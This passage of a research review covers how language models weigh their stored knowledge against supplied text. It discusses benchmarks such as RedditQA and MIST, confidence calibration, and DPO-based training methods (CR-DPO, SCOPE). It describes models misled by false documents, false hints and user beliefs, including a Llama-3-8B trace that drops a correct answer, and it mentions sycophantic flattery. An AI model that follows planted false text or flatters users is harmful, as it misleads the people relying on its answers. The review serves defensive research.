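# Preference training that teaches language models to spot misleading text and weigh their own confidence

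## When a model should believe the text it is given

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn facts during training and store them in their numerical weights. When they answer a question, they may also have other text to draw on, such as a web page from a search tool, a document, or a remark by the user. Sometimes that text and the stored knowledge support different answers, and the model has to decide how to respond. A recent line of research tries to improve this decision by training models on pairs of better and worse responses.

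Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, give a simple example of a model wrongly trusting the text it is given. Asked "Richard Daley was mayor of which city for 21 years?" with no other text supplied, Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, correctly answers Chicago. The researchers then added a false document in which Daley was mayor of Philadelphia, and prompted the model to reason about which answer to trust. The model wrote that Richard J. Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, which is 21 years. It then wrote that it had no specific information about his time as mayor anywhere else, noted the document's detail about his achievements and Philadelphia's landmarks, and concluded that the answer was Philadelphia. The researchers point out that Daley's 21 years in Chicago, which the model had already stated, answer the question whatever he did in another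 city.

In this example, Chicago is the model's *internal answer*, the one it gives from its own knowledge when no text is supplied. The document is the *context*, which means any text supplied with the question. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the context supports a different answer from the internal one.

Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that the knowledge stored in a model's weights is incomplete and goes out of date, and that retraining to correct it is expensive. Retrieval-augmented generation is meant to fill those gaps by fetching documents and placing them in the prompt, but it can't help if the documents never change the model's answers.

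*ConflictBank* (2024), a benchmark, separates three causes of conflict: false information, facts that have changed over time, and words with more than one meaning. When facts change, either the document or the model's training data may be out of date. Augenstein adds a fourth cause, disputed facts, where the answer depends on the viewpoint. Huang and colleagues told the annotators of one of their test sets to discard such questions, because this kind of test needs one answer that anyone can verify.

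Researchers disagree about whether models favour their stored knowledge or the documents they are given when the two conflict. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, cites some studies in which models rely too much on stored knowledge and others in which they follow the documents. It also cites a study in which models readily accepted a coherent document when it was the only evidence, but favoured their stored answer when the prompt held evidence on both sides. Huang and colleagues supply one document at a time, the arrangement in which that study found models most receptive.

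### The four cases

The model's internal answer and the context can each be right or wrong, so there are four cases. When both are right, the model should stick with that answer. When only the context is right, it should take its answer from the context. When only the internal answer is right, as with Daley, it should keep that answer. When both are wrong, choosing either would be a mistake, so the best reply is that it does not know.

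Huang and colleagues set goals for the first three cases but not for the case where both sources fail. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) address that case in *Divide-Then-Align*. They sort questions by whether the model can answer unaided and whether the retrieved passages contain the answer, then train the model to reply "I don't know" when neither holds. For Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, 1,241 of 3,610 test questions from the Natural Questions dataset fell into that group, about a third. In that group they mark even the correct answer as the worse response, because they argue that rewarding an unsupported answer encourages speculation. Their division differs from the one above in that a passage that lacks the answer may simply be off the subject, whereas a false document supports a definite wrong answer.

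A model cannot directly tell whether the document or its own memory is correct. It can compare the document's answer with the one it learned in training, but agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right, because both sources may contain the same widespread error. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict does not show which.

### Scoring a model on true and false text

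Huang and colleagues ask each question twice, once with a context that supports the right answer and once with a context that supports a wrong one. *True-context accuracy* is the share of questions the model gets right with the true context. *False-context accuracy* is the share it gets right with the false one. The *situated faithfulness score* is the average of the two:

score = (true-context accuracy + false-context accuracy) / 2

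The maximum score is below 100%. True-context accuracy can in principle reach 100%, because a true document can lead a model to the right answer on every question. But a false document cannot supply an answer the model lacks, so false-context accuracy cannot exceed *closed-book accuracy*, the share of questions the model gets right with no context. If closed-book accuracy is *p*, the maximum score is the average of these two limits, (100% + *p*) / 2.

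Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions unaided, and consider three ways it might treat documents.

| Policy | True-context accuracy | False-context accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every document | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Ignore every document | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always pick the right source | 100% | 60% | 80% |

Ignoring every document beats following every document here, as it does whenever closed-book accuracy is above 50%. The advantage grows with the model's knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a closed-book accuracy of 90.7% on TriviaQA, a set of fairly easy trivia questions, so it could have scored that much by ignoring every document, when the ceiling was about 95.4%. A high score is therefore weak evidence of good judgement in a knowledgeable model, and one has to look at true-context accuracy separately.

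Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, raise this objection to tests that compare only plain questions with misleading ones, because a model that ignores all context looks robust on them. They add correct and irrelevant context as controls, and require a model to reject the misleading text, benefit from the correct text and be unaffected by the irrelevant text. They also measure harm more directly with a *correct-to-wrong rate*, which is the share of questions a model gets right without context that it then gets wrong with misleading context. Accuracy with false context does not separate these errors from questions the model could not answer anyway. If the model in the example fell to 45% with false documents, and every loss came from the 60 questions it could answer, the rate would be 15 out of 60, or 25%.

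The situated faithfulness score also gives true and false documents equal weight, but Augenstein reports that conflicts are rare in the text real systems retrieve and that synthetic test sets exaggerate their effect. If only one document in twenty were false, the model in the example would get 95% right by following everything, 60% by ignoring everything and 98% by always picking the right source. Ignoring documents, which came out ahead in the table, would then be by far the worst policy.

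In practice, the ceiling is a close guide to what a model can achieve, but not a strict limit. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on ClashEval, a question set from another group, it got 20.0% right with no context and 25.3% right with false context and a prompt warning that the document might be unreliable. That is a difference of about 16 answers out of 300, and chance may account for some of it. A false document may also contain true details that help recall, and on a multiple-choice question, a model that judges the document false can rule out its answer and guess among the rest.

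### Confidence and calibration

To choose between its own answer and the document's, a model needs some estimate of how likely each is to be right. Researchers call this estimate *confidence*, without implying that the model feels anything. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three places to look for it: the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, a statement such as "I am 80% sure", and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model may have sound word probabilities but make poor statements about its own certainty, or the reverse. This matters here because some methods apply a numerical rule to the probabilities, while others use *confidence reasoning*, in which the model writes out how sure it is of its internal answer and how reliable the context looks.

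A model's confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the model is right. For example, a model that is 40% confident should be right 40% of the time (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*). *Expected calibration error* measures how far a model is from this, with zero being perfect. To calculate it, one groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

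A model needs more than calibration to choose between sources. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Sarfati and colleagues stress that a confidence signal can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

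The model with 60 right answers out of 100 illustrates how the two measures relate to trust. Suppose it gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 50, of which 20 are right. The gaps are 10 and 20 points, so the expected calibration error is 15 points. The AUROC is about 0.71. Under one of the rules that Huang and colleagues tested, the model keeps its internal answer if its confidence is above 50% and otherwise takes the document's. Its confidence here is always above 50%, so it ignores every document and scores 60%.

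Correcting the two confidence levels to their true values, 80% and 40%, brings the calibration error to zero. The rule now keeps the model's answers in the first group and defers to the document on the second. True-context accuracy is 90%, false-context accuracy is 40%, and the score rises to 65%. The AUROC is unchanged because the answers are still in the same order. The rule cannot gain the remaining 15 points to the ceiling until the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more cleanly.

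Huang and colleagues got mixed results when they made this kind of correction to Llama-3-8B. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the calibration error fell from 23.9 to 5.9 points and the situated faithfulness score rose from 58.5% to 62.5%. On TriviaQA, the error fell from 13.6 to 6.8 points, but the score also fell, from 73.8% to 71.7%. AUROC hardly changed on either dataset. Better calibration can help a rule that compares confidence with a fixed threshold, but it does not guarantee better choices.

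### Mistaken text and deceptive text

None of these measures depends on why a document is wrong. Huang and colleagues list deliberate disinformation, online misinformation, careless human input and outdated data as sources of unreliable text. Their own test set of Reddit posts consists of real factual mistakes. In one post, a writer arguing about refugee policy claims that Australia permanently resettles 80,000 refugees a year; the annotators, using government figures, put the annual number between 10,000 and 20,000 for 2010 to 2020. Nothing in the post suggests an intent to deceive. For several other datasets, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite accurate documents so that they led to a wrong answer, but they did not do this to deceive readers.

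Huang and colleagues did not distinguish errors from lies in their training data. To produce examples of good reasoning about false documents, they told the model that its own answer was correct and that the document's answer was "deceptive". They used the same wording for mistaken Reddit posts and for fabricated text. "Deceptive" therefore means only "wrong" in these data, and a model trained on them has no examples from which to learn the difference.

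Sun and colleagues prefer the word "misleading". Their annotators wrote forum replies, answer keys and lecture notes that point to a plausible wrong answer, and reviewers checked that the answer was clearly wrong but realistic. They did not assess intent either, so *misleading context* means context that supports a wrong answer, whether by mistake or by design. The difference would matter in a security setting, but Sun and colleagues say theirs is not one. A deceiver can pick the questions a model is least sure about and imitate a reliable source, while honest mistakes don't target a model's weaknesses. Success against mistakes may therefore overstate how well a model resists deliberate deception.

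Preference training takes a better and a worse response to the same prompt and adjusts the model to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. Researchers tried it here because a pair can show the model both a sound and an unsound assessment of the same document. Training a model only to imitate good responses shows it just the sound assessment, and Huang and colleagues think it also ties the model too closely to a single line of reasoning.

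## Benchmark measurements: how often models are misled and how well they know what they know

Measuring how often false text misleads a model requires questions with known answers and documents that contain wrong answers to them. Huang and colleagues found many question sets with accurate human-written documents but none that focused on inaccurate ones, so they built RedditQA from Reddit posts.

A program first picked out posts that made significant factual claims. GPT-4o then looked for claims that were wrong or doubtful. For each such claim, it wrote a multiple-choice question with the right answer, a wrong answer and two plausible alternatives, and another program checked that the post supported the wrong answer. Human annotators then verified every question against sources such as government websites and textbooks, fixing faulty questions where they could and discarding the others. This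 left 226 questions, of which 176 formed the test set. The true documents are passages from reliable websites or explanations that the annotators wrote themselves, so they differ from the posts in style as well as accuracy.

For three other question sets, the researchers made false documents out of true ones. They retrieved web pages for the questions in TriviaQA, Natural Questions and FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. If a page did not support the right answer, GPT-4o wrote a passage that did. GPT-4o then altered each true passage so that it led to a wrong answer. The researchers filtered out giveaway words such as "fake" and "imaginary", though subtler traces of the rewriting may remain. For PopQA, they used passages from an existing collection and reworded ambiguous questions such as "Who directs Amy?", which could refer to several films. ClashEval came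 with its own true and altered passages. Its questions are the hardest of the six sets for a model to answer without a document.

The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy, in per cent, when the prompt simply supplied the document and told the model to use it.

| Question set | No document | True document | False document |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 84.1 | 94.9 | 12.5 |
| TriviaQA | 90.7 | 96.0 | 23.3 |
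| PopQA | 81.0 | 97.3 | 12.3 |
| Natural Questions | 66.7 | 88.7 | 12.7 |
| FreshQA | 63.3 | 93.7 | 5.7 |
| ClashEval | 39.0 | 84.7 | 24.7 |

On RedditQA, false posts cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.1% to 12.5%, half of what random guessing among four options would give. With the posts, it got wrong at least 85% of the questions it had answered correctly without them, so ignorance can't explain the drop. GPT-4o had also flagged the claims in these posts as wrong or doubtful when the researchers were building the dataset. Across the six datasets, its situated faithfulness score averaged 53.9%, compared with the 70.8% it would have scored by ignoring every document.

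### How much depends on the prompt

This result partly reflects obedience to the prompt, which told the model to use the document and gave three worked examples that all took their answers from documents. Huang and colleagues also tried a prompt they call ImplicitSCR (implicit self-guided confidence reasoning). It warns that the document may not be trustworthy, asks the model to judge the document's reliability, and tells it to draw on its own knowledge as well. It also puts the question before the document. The model answers without writing out any reasoning.

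With this prompt, GPT-4o mini's false-context accuracy on RedditQA rose from 12.5% to 79.0%, almost as high as its closed-book accuracy of 80.7%. Its true-context accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 91.5%. Gains on the other datasets were smaller. On TriviaQA, false-context accuracy rose from 12.3% to 48.0%, still well below the closed-book accuracy of 81.7%. RedditQA may be easier because its answer options help the model recall the right answer, or because a Reddit post looks less reliable than a passage altered by GPT-4o.

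Much of the improvement comes from putting the question before the document. In a preliminary experiment with false documents only, GPT-4o mini got 46% right on RedditQA when the document came first and 78.8% when the question came first. On TriviaQA the figures were 33.3% and 48%. The question-first results almost match those for ImplicitSCR, which suggests that the researchers used the same warning in both orders. The order matters possibly because a language model processes text from start to finish, so it can begin to recall an answer before it reaches a document that contradicts it. Without true documents, the experiment doesn't show whether the order improved the model's judgement or only made it rely more on its own knowledge.

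Instructions have large effects on newer models too. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed a single false sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. With no instruction about how to treat the sentence, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These rates include questions the models could not answer anyway, but GPT-5.5 got 62.0% of the questions right with no context, so it must have abandoned at least 97% of its correct answers.

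On 100 PopQA questions, Jeripity Venkata instead told the models in the prompt that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge. GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence 6.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11.8%. Two open models still followed it much more often, Llama 4 Maverick in 50.6% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8%. The instruction is not a general remedy, because it tells a model to disregard the document even when the document is right, and Jeripity Venkata tested it only on false sentences. Following the sentence is also not always a clear mistake, since someone who puts a statement directly before a question may well want an answer based on it.

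The models were harder to mislead about well-known facts than obscure ones, at least when they had already given an answer. When GPT-5.5 had answered earlier in the conversation, a false sentence changed its answer for 94.6% of questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 71.0% of questions about the most-viewed. This fits the idea that models resist more when they are surer. Augenstein reports that false text overrode unchanging facts more easily than facts that change often, which fits less well, since one would expect a model to be surer of unchanging facts.

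### MIST: one question in four versions

MIST, short for Misleading Signal Testbed, adds text to questions without telling models how to treat it. Sun and colleagues adapted 800 of its 1,000 questions from existing tests of mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge. Their annotators wrote the other 200, which are longer and cover matters such as workplace policies and household finance. Each question appears with no context, with misleading context, with correct context and with irrelevant context. Only the context changes between the four versions, so any difference in accuracy comes from the added text. A second annotator checked every item, and an adjudicator settled disagreements.

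One question asks which pack of a product is the best value: 8 for $14, 3 for $6 or 24 for $36. The right answer is the 24-pack, at $1.50 a unit. The misleading version includes a solutions PDF that marks the 3-pack as the answer, while the PDF in the correct version marks the 24-pack. In the irrelevant version, the handout is a draft with this entry missing. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, chose the 3-pack in the misleading version and answered correctly in every other version.

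As the example shows, a model can work out many MIST answers from the question itself, so its internal answer is often calculated. Most of the questions that Huang and colleagues used require the model to remember facts.

The correct-to-wrong rate, which Sun and colleagues abbreviate as SC2W, compares the first two versions of each question. Let *a* be 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly in a given version and 0 if it does not. Then

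SC2W = Σᵢ 1[*a*ᵢ(no context) = 1 and *a*ᵢ(misleading) = 0] / Σᵢ 1[*a*ᵢ(no context) = 1]

where 1[...] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the questions that the model gets right unaided, and the numerator counts those it then loses.

Misleading context lowered the accuracy of all 23 models that had no special training, by an average of 17.1 percentage points. The table shows a selection, including the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. All figures are percentages.

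| Model | No context | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0 | 86.1 | 98.5 | 96.1 | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0 | 84.7 | 97.9 | 96.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9 | 84.5 | 98.8 | 96.7 | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.1 | 80.4 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 73.1 | 98.6 | 96.4 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
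| Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | 93.3 | 56.7 | 98.1 | 93.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 39.5 | 32.3 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 50.1 |

Models that answer the questions accurately without context don't necessarily resist misleading text well. The first seven models in the table all get between 93% and 97% right without context, yet their correct-to-wrong rates range from 10.5% to 39.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 switched from a correct answer to a wrong one about twice as often as its successor, Opus 4.8, although the two were almost equally accurate without context.

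For weak models, the SC2W rate partly measures instability. Qwen2.5-0.5B lost half of its correct answers, which alone would have lowered its accuracy by about 20 points. Its accuracy fell by only 7 points, so it must have gained about 13 points on questions it had previously got wrong. A model that is largely guessing will change many answers whenever the prompt changes, and SC2W counts every change from right to wrong as harm from the misleading text. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from wrong answers becoming right, so its 10.5% is a cleaner measure of that harm.

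The correct-context version has the opposite weakness, because it reveals little about strong models. GPT-5.5 scored 98.5% with correct context, but it gets 96.0% right unaided, so it would score about that much even if it ignored the context. Correct context can help on only about 4% of the questions, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model uses true text when it needs it.

Sun and colleagues also broke the rate down by the kind of source the misleading text was attributed to. The table gives the percentages for three models.

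| Apparent source | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved document | 25.5 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Answer key | 18.3 | 60.9 | 46.2 |
| Lecture note | 14.4 | 48.4 | 27.3 |
| Search snippet | 13.3 | 41.6 | 17.5 |
| Teaching assistant's note | 12.4 | 43.4 | 34.9 |
| Calculator note | 5.2 | 21.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 2.9 | 17.0 | 24.7 |
| Forum reply | 2.6 | 15.8 | 26.5 |
| User's belief | 0.0 | 14.3 | 37.2 |

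GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-4B deferred mostly to sources that look authoritative, which is reasonable up to a point, since real answer keys are usually right. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, was much more likely to agree with the user. But each question has only one misleading version, so some of the difference between sources may come from the questions each was paired with.

GPT-5.5's rate also varied greatly with the form of the answer, from 0.7% on questions with a numerical answer to 10.0% on multiple-choice questions and 26.4% on yes-or-no questions. A model can often recalculate a number and see that the suggested one is wrong. This probably helps to explain why GPT-5.5 kept about 90% of its correct answers in MIST but almost none in the PopQA test. The higher MIST figure is therefore not evidence that newer models have stopped following false statements about plain facts.

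### Whether larger models resist better

Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fool*, compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four open families: Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral. They added a short false hint to multiple-choice questions, such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)", and counted the option the model rated most probable as its answer. Stronger models start from higher accuracy, so the researchers divided each fall in accuracy by the original accuracy to get a relative drop.

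In every family, the larger model had the smaller relative drop on average. On MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 68% to 14%, a relative drop of 79%. The 70-billion-parameter version fell from 82% to 58%, a relative drop of 29%.

To check whether the larger models were ignoring the hints, Samsami and colleagues gave the same models true hints. On MMLU, the larger Llama model's accuracy rose from 82% to 99%, so it was using them. It followed the hint on nearly all the questions it could not answer, yet kept most of its own correct answers when the hint was false. Its situated faithfulness score, the average of its accuracy with true and false hints, was about 79%, against a ceiling of 91%. The smaller model scored 57%, against a ceiling of 84%.

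In a second check, the models were instructed to choose a wrong answer on purpose. Except in the Gemma family, larger models generally complied more often, which is further evidence that they were attending to the prompt.

The researchers also considered whether the larger models had memorised the test. They gave models only the answer options from MMLU, without the questions. Most models still did better than chance, including one whose training data contained no MMLU questions, so above-chance accuracy on the options alone does not prove memorisation. But the experiment did not test whether a memorised answer is harder to override, and the researchers accept that memorisation may contribute.

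Larger models are not always more resistant to misleading text. On LogiQA 2, a test of logical reasoning, the larger model had the bigger relative drop in all four families. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the larger Llama model fell from 66% to 3%. In MIST, Qwen2.5-14B had a correct-to-wrong rate of 22.9%, slightly above the 20.1% of the 7-billion-parameter version. Augenstein reports that larger models use context better on average, but that a smaller model with the right technique can outdo them.

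### Confidence in the model's own answer and in the document's

A model that takes hints only when it lacks the answer must have some signal of what it knows. Huang and colleagues measured one such signal, the probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer. They measured it for the model's internal answer and for an answer it took from the document, and calculated the AUROC of each, which is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

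For Llama-3-8B's internal answers, AUROC ranged from 0.67 on RedditQA to 0.81 on PopQA. For its answers from documents, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.58, which is close to chance. GPT-4o judged its internal answers somewhat better, with AUROC between 0.72 and 0.86, but it judged its answers from documents hardly any better, with AUROC between 0.42 and 0.64.

The likely reason is that the second probability, the model's confidence when it has to answer from a document, depends on how plainly the document states an answer, and a false document can state one as plainly as a true document. Asking the model directly whether the document is correct works better. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 62.1% when they accepted the document's answer only if its probability was high enough, and 72.4% when they accepted it only if GPT-4o replied "True" to the question of whether the document was correct.

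### Fixed rules and written reasoning

The most successful simple rule, InternalConf, applies the 50% rule from the earlier worked example to the probability of the internal answer, which is the better of the two signals. The model never compares the two answers.

ExplicitSCR asks the model to do that weighing in writing. The model first gives an internal answer and a document answer in response to separate prompts. A third prompt supplies both answers and the document, and asks the model to explain how it reached its own answer and how sure it is, check the document against the facts it knows, and then choose. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the internal answer is that Paul Caillaud was a football player, while the document describes a French pharmacist and politician. The sample reasoning accepts the document because no team comes to mind and the document gives specific details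 about his political career.

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, across the six question sets. The plain prompt tells the model to use the document.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, true | Llama-3-8B, false | Llama-3-8B, score | GPT-4o mini, true | GPT-4o mini, false | GPT-4o mini, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 91.8 | 10.2 | 51.0 | 93.3 | 10.1 | 51.7 |
| ImplicitSCR | 86.4 | 25.0 | 55.7 | 91.6 | 46.2 | 68.9 |
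| ExplicitSCR | 79.5 | 27.5 | 53.5 | 87.1 | 51.9 | 69.5 |
| InternalConf | 74.1 | 43.3 | 58.7 | 81.4 | 52.5 | 66.9 |

The rule did better overall with Llama-3-8B, and written reasoning did better with GPT-4o mini. On true documents, ExplicitSCR scored about 5 or 6 points higher than the rule with both models, because a model that reads a document can recognise good evidence that the rule would have rejected. On false documents, ExplicitSCR scored less than a point below the rule with GPT-4o mini, but nearly 16 points below it with Llama-3-8B.

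Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to Llama-3-8B's weaker reasoning. In the Richard Daley example, the model recalled the right facts but still gave the document's answer. InternalConf protects such a model because it measures confidence before the document appears, so a persuasive document can't lower that confidence. A model that reasons well needs that protection less, and the rule mainly discards evidence it could use. GPT-4o fits this pattern, since the better of the two prompted methods raised its score to about 78%, compared with 74.3% for the rule.

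Writing out the reasoning helped GPT-4o mini only slightly. ExplicitSCR beat ImplicitSCR by 0.6 points, so most of the improvement over the plain prompt came with the warning and the change of order. On Llama-3-8B, writing out the reasoning made the score worse.

InternalConf is also sensitive to the choice of threshold. On ClashEval, where GPT-4o mini can answer only 20.0% of the questions unaided, the rule kept too many wrong answers and scored 42.6%, below the 48.7% the model got with the plain prompt. Huang and colleagues then tuned the threshold separately for each question set, using extra questions with half true and half false documents. This raised GPT-4o mini's average from 66.9% to 67.8%, still below ExplicitSCR, and no single threshold was best for every set.

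The best threshold also depends on how many documents are false. Suppose the model's confidence is well calibrated and a share *q* of documents is right, whatever the question. The model should then keep its own answer only when its confidence *p* is greater than *q*. A threshold of 50% suits a test in which half the documents are false. If 95% of documents were right, the threshold should be 95%, and a rule tuned on the half-false test would reject far too many true documents. Written reasoning needs no threshold and can consider each document's content, but Llama-3-8B reasoned too poorly to benefit. Huang and colleagues designed their training method, CR-DPO, to improve that reasoning.

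## Theory: what a preference pair can and cannot teach

CR-DPO and SCOPE, Sun and colleagues' training method, both train a model on pairs of responses, one *chosen* and one *rejected*. Both build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which turns these pairs into a loss, a quantity that training reduces. What a model can learn from the pairs depends on what this loss measures.

### How DPO turns preferences into a loss

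A model's *policy*, π(y | x), is the probability it assigns to a response y given a prompt x. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The *log-ratio*, log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], measures how far training has moved the probability of a response. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and a rise of one nat makes a response about 2.7 times as likely.

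Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method first trains a separate reward model to give each response a score, r(x, y), and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. A standard assumption links the scores to people's preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

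The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

The language model is then trained to maximise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is β times the average log-ratio of the model's own responses, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. The policy that does best on this objective is

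π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, one can rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same.

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

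r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

and the last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. It therefore cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. The preference probability now depends only on the two log-ratios, so the separate reward model is unnecessary. DPO trains the policy directly to make the observed preferences as probable as possible:

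loss = −log σ(margin), where margin = β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected)

Before training, both log-ratios are zero. The table compares that starting point with two possible results of training, with β set to 0.1.

| | Chosen (nats) | Rejected (nats) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
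| Both fall | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

A chosen response that gains 2 nats becomes about seven times as likely, while one that loses 1 nat drops to 37% of its earlier probability. The training loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the gap. If both responses become less likely, the lost probability must go to other responses, and the pair doesn't determine which ones. In the Richard Daley example, training could make Philadelphia much less likely, Chicago somewhat less likely, and a third city more likely.

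### Keeping the chosen response likely

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) observed this in practice in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not. Under plain DPO, the chosen solutions became less likely as training went on, although their lead over the rejected ones kept growing. A likely reason is that two solutions to the same problem share much of their wording, so an update that lowers one tends to lower the other.

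Pang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss:

total loss = DPO loss − α × log π(chosen | x) / length of chosen

Lowering this total requires the chosen response to be probable in itself, as well as more probable relative to the rejected one. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, accuracy on new problems after one round of training was 73.1%, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs and 55.6% for the untrained model. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone reached 65.2% and made the rejected solutions more likely too, so including the rejected solutions in training also helped.

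Plain DPO pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response with a strength of β × σ(−margin), which is 0.05 at the start and falls to about 0.005 once the margin reaches 3. For a chosen response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), the added term pushes with a constant strength of 0.01. The added term is therefore weaker than the DPO term at first and about twice as strong later, when DPO has mostly finished separating the pair.

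A fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always harmful. *AIPO* (2024) tested a variant of DPO in which both responses became less likely and performance still improved, though its final method includes the likelihood term as a safeguard. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that adding the term also works better than plain DPO for stopping models from flattering users. Huang and colleagues used the term in CR-DPO, while Sun and colleagues kept the standard loss.

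### Different strategies that fit the same pairs

The likelihood term makes the chosen response more probable, but it does not determine how the model produces it. When a text conflicts with the model's internal answer, the model could choose between them in at least five ways. It could always follow the text, or always give its internal answer. It could rely on a style cue, such as rejecting text that sounds like an advertisement, or on the type of source, such as accepting textbooks and rejecting forum posts. Or it could weigh its confidence in its own answer against the reliability of the text, which is what researchers want.

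The pairs determine whether training can distinguish between these strategies. The Daley question would make a *false-context pair*, in which the chosen response keeps the internal answer. The Paul Caillaud question would make a *true-context pair*, in which the chosen response follows the text. In *matched pairs*, true and false texts are alike in style and source, so the model can't use either feature to tell which texts are true.

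The table shows whether each strategy would produce the chosen answer. We assume that the false texts share a style and a type of source that the true ones lack, unless the texts are matched. For the last row, we also assume that the model's confidence is a perfect guide.

| Strategy | False-context pairs | True-context pairs | Matched pairs, answer known | Matched pairs, some answers known and some not |
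|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the context | No | Yes | No | No |
| Always give the internal answer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Follow a style cue | Yes | Yes | Only by rejecting every text | No |
| Go by type of source | Yes | Yes | Only by rejecting every text | No |
| Weigh confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four of the five strategies fit false-context pairs. If each produced a margin of 0.5 on every pair, each would have a loss of 0.474, so the loss would not favour careful judgement over blanket distrust. Which strategy the model learns would then depend on its existing behaviour and on which change is easiest to make.

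With true-context pairs added, the model can't fit the data by always distrusting the context, because its internal answer is sometimes the rejected one. Huang and colleagues include such pairs. But the model can still fit every pair by relying on a cue, such as style or source, that separates the true texts from the false ones. Preventing this requires true and false texts that match in style and source, both for questions the model can answer and for questions it can't.

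Matching alone isn't enough. Sun and colleagues train on the same four kinds of version as MIST, but they select questions that the model already answers correctly without context. A model that always gave its internal answer would be right in nearly all of their pairs. The pairs with correct text do discourage a model from contradicting every text it sees, but they don't directly train it to take an answer from a text when it has none of its own. It has to retain that ability from before this training.

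Even with the pairs in the last column, a model could take one shortcut by following the InternalConf rule without judging the text. Training it to judge the text would require pairs in which it is equally unsure of its own answer but the texts differ in something it can check, such as a date that contradicts another fact it knows.

The share of false texts in training matters too, for the same reason that it affects the best threshold for InternalConf.

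### Answers alone and written reasoning

Suppose the two responses in the Daley pair are just "Chicago" and "Philadelphia". The loss depends only on the probabilities of those two words. Any process inside the model that makes "Chicago" more likely relative to "Philadelphia" lowers the loss, whether it recalls Daley's years in office or reacts to the document's tone.

When the response contains reasoning before the answer, its log-probability is the sum of two parts:

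log π(reasoning, answer | x) = log π(reasoning | x) + log π(answer | x, reasoning)

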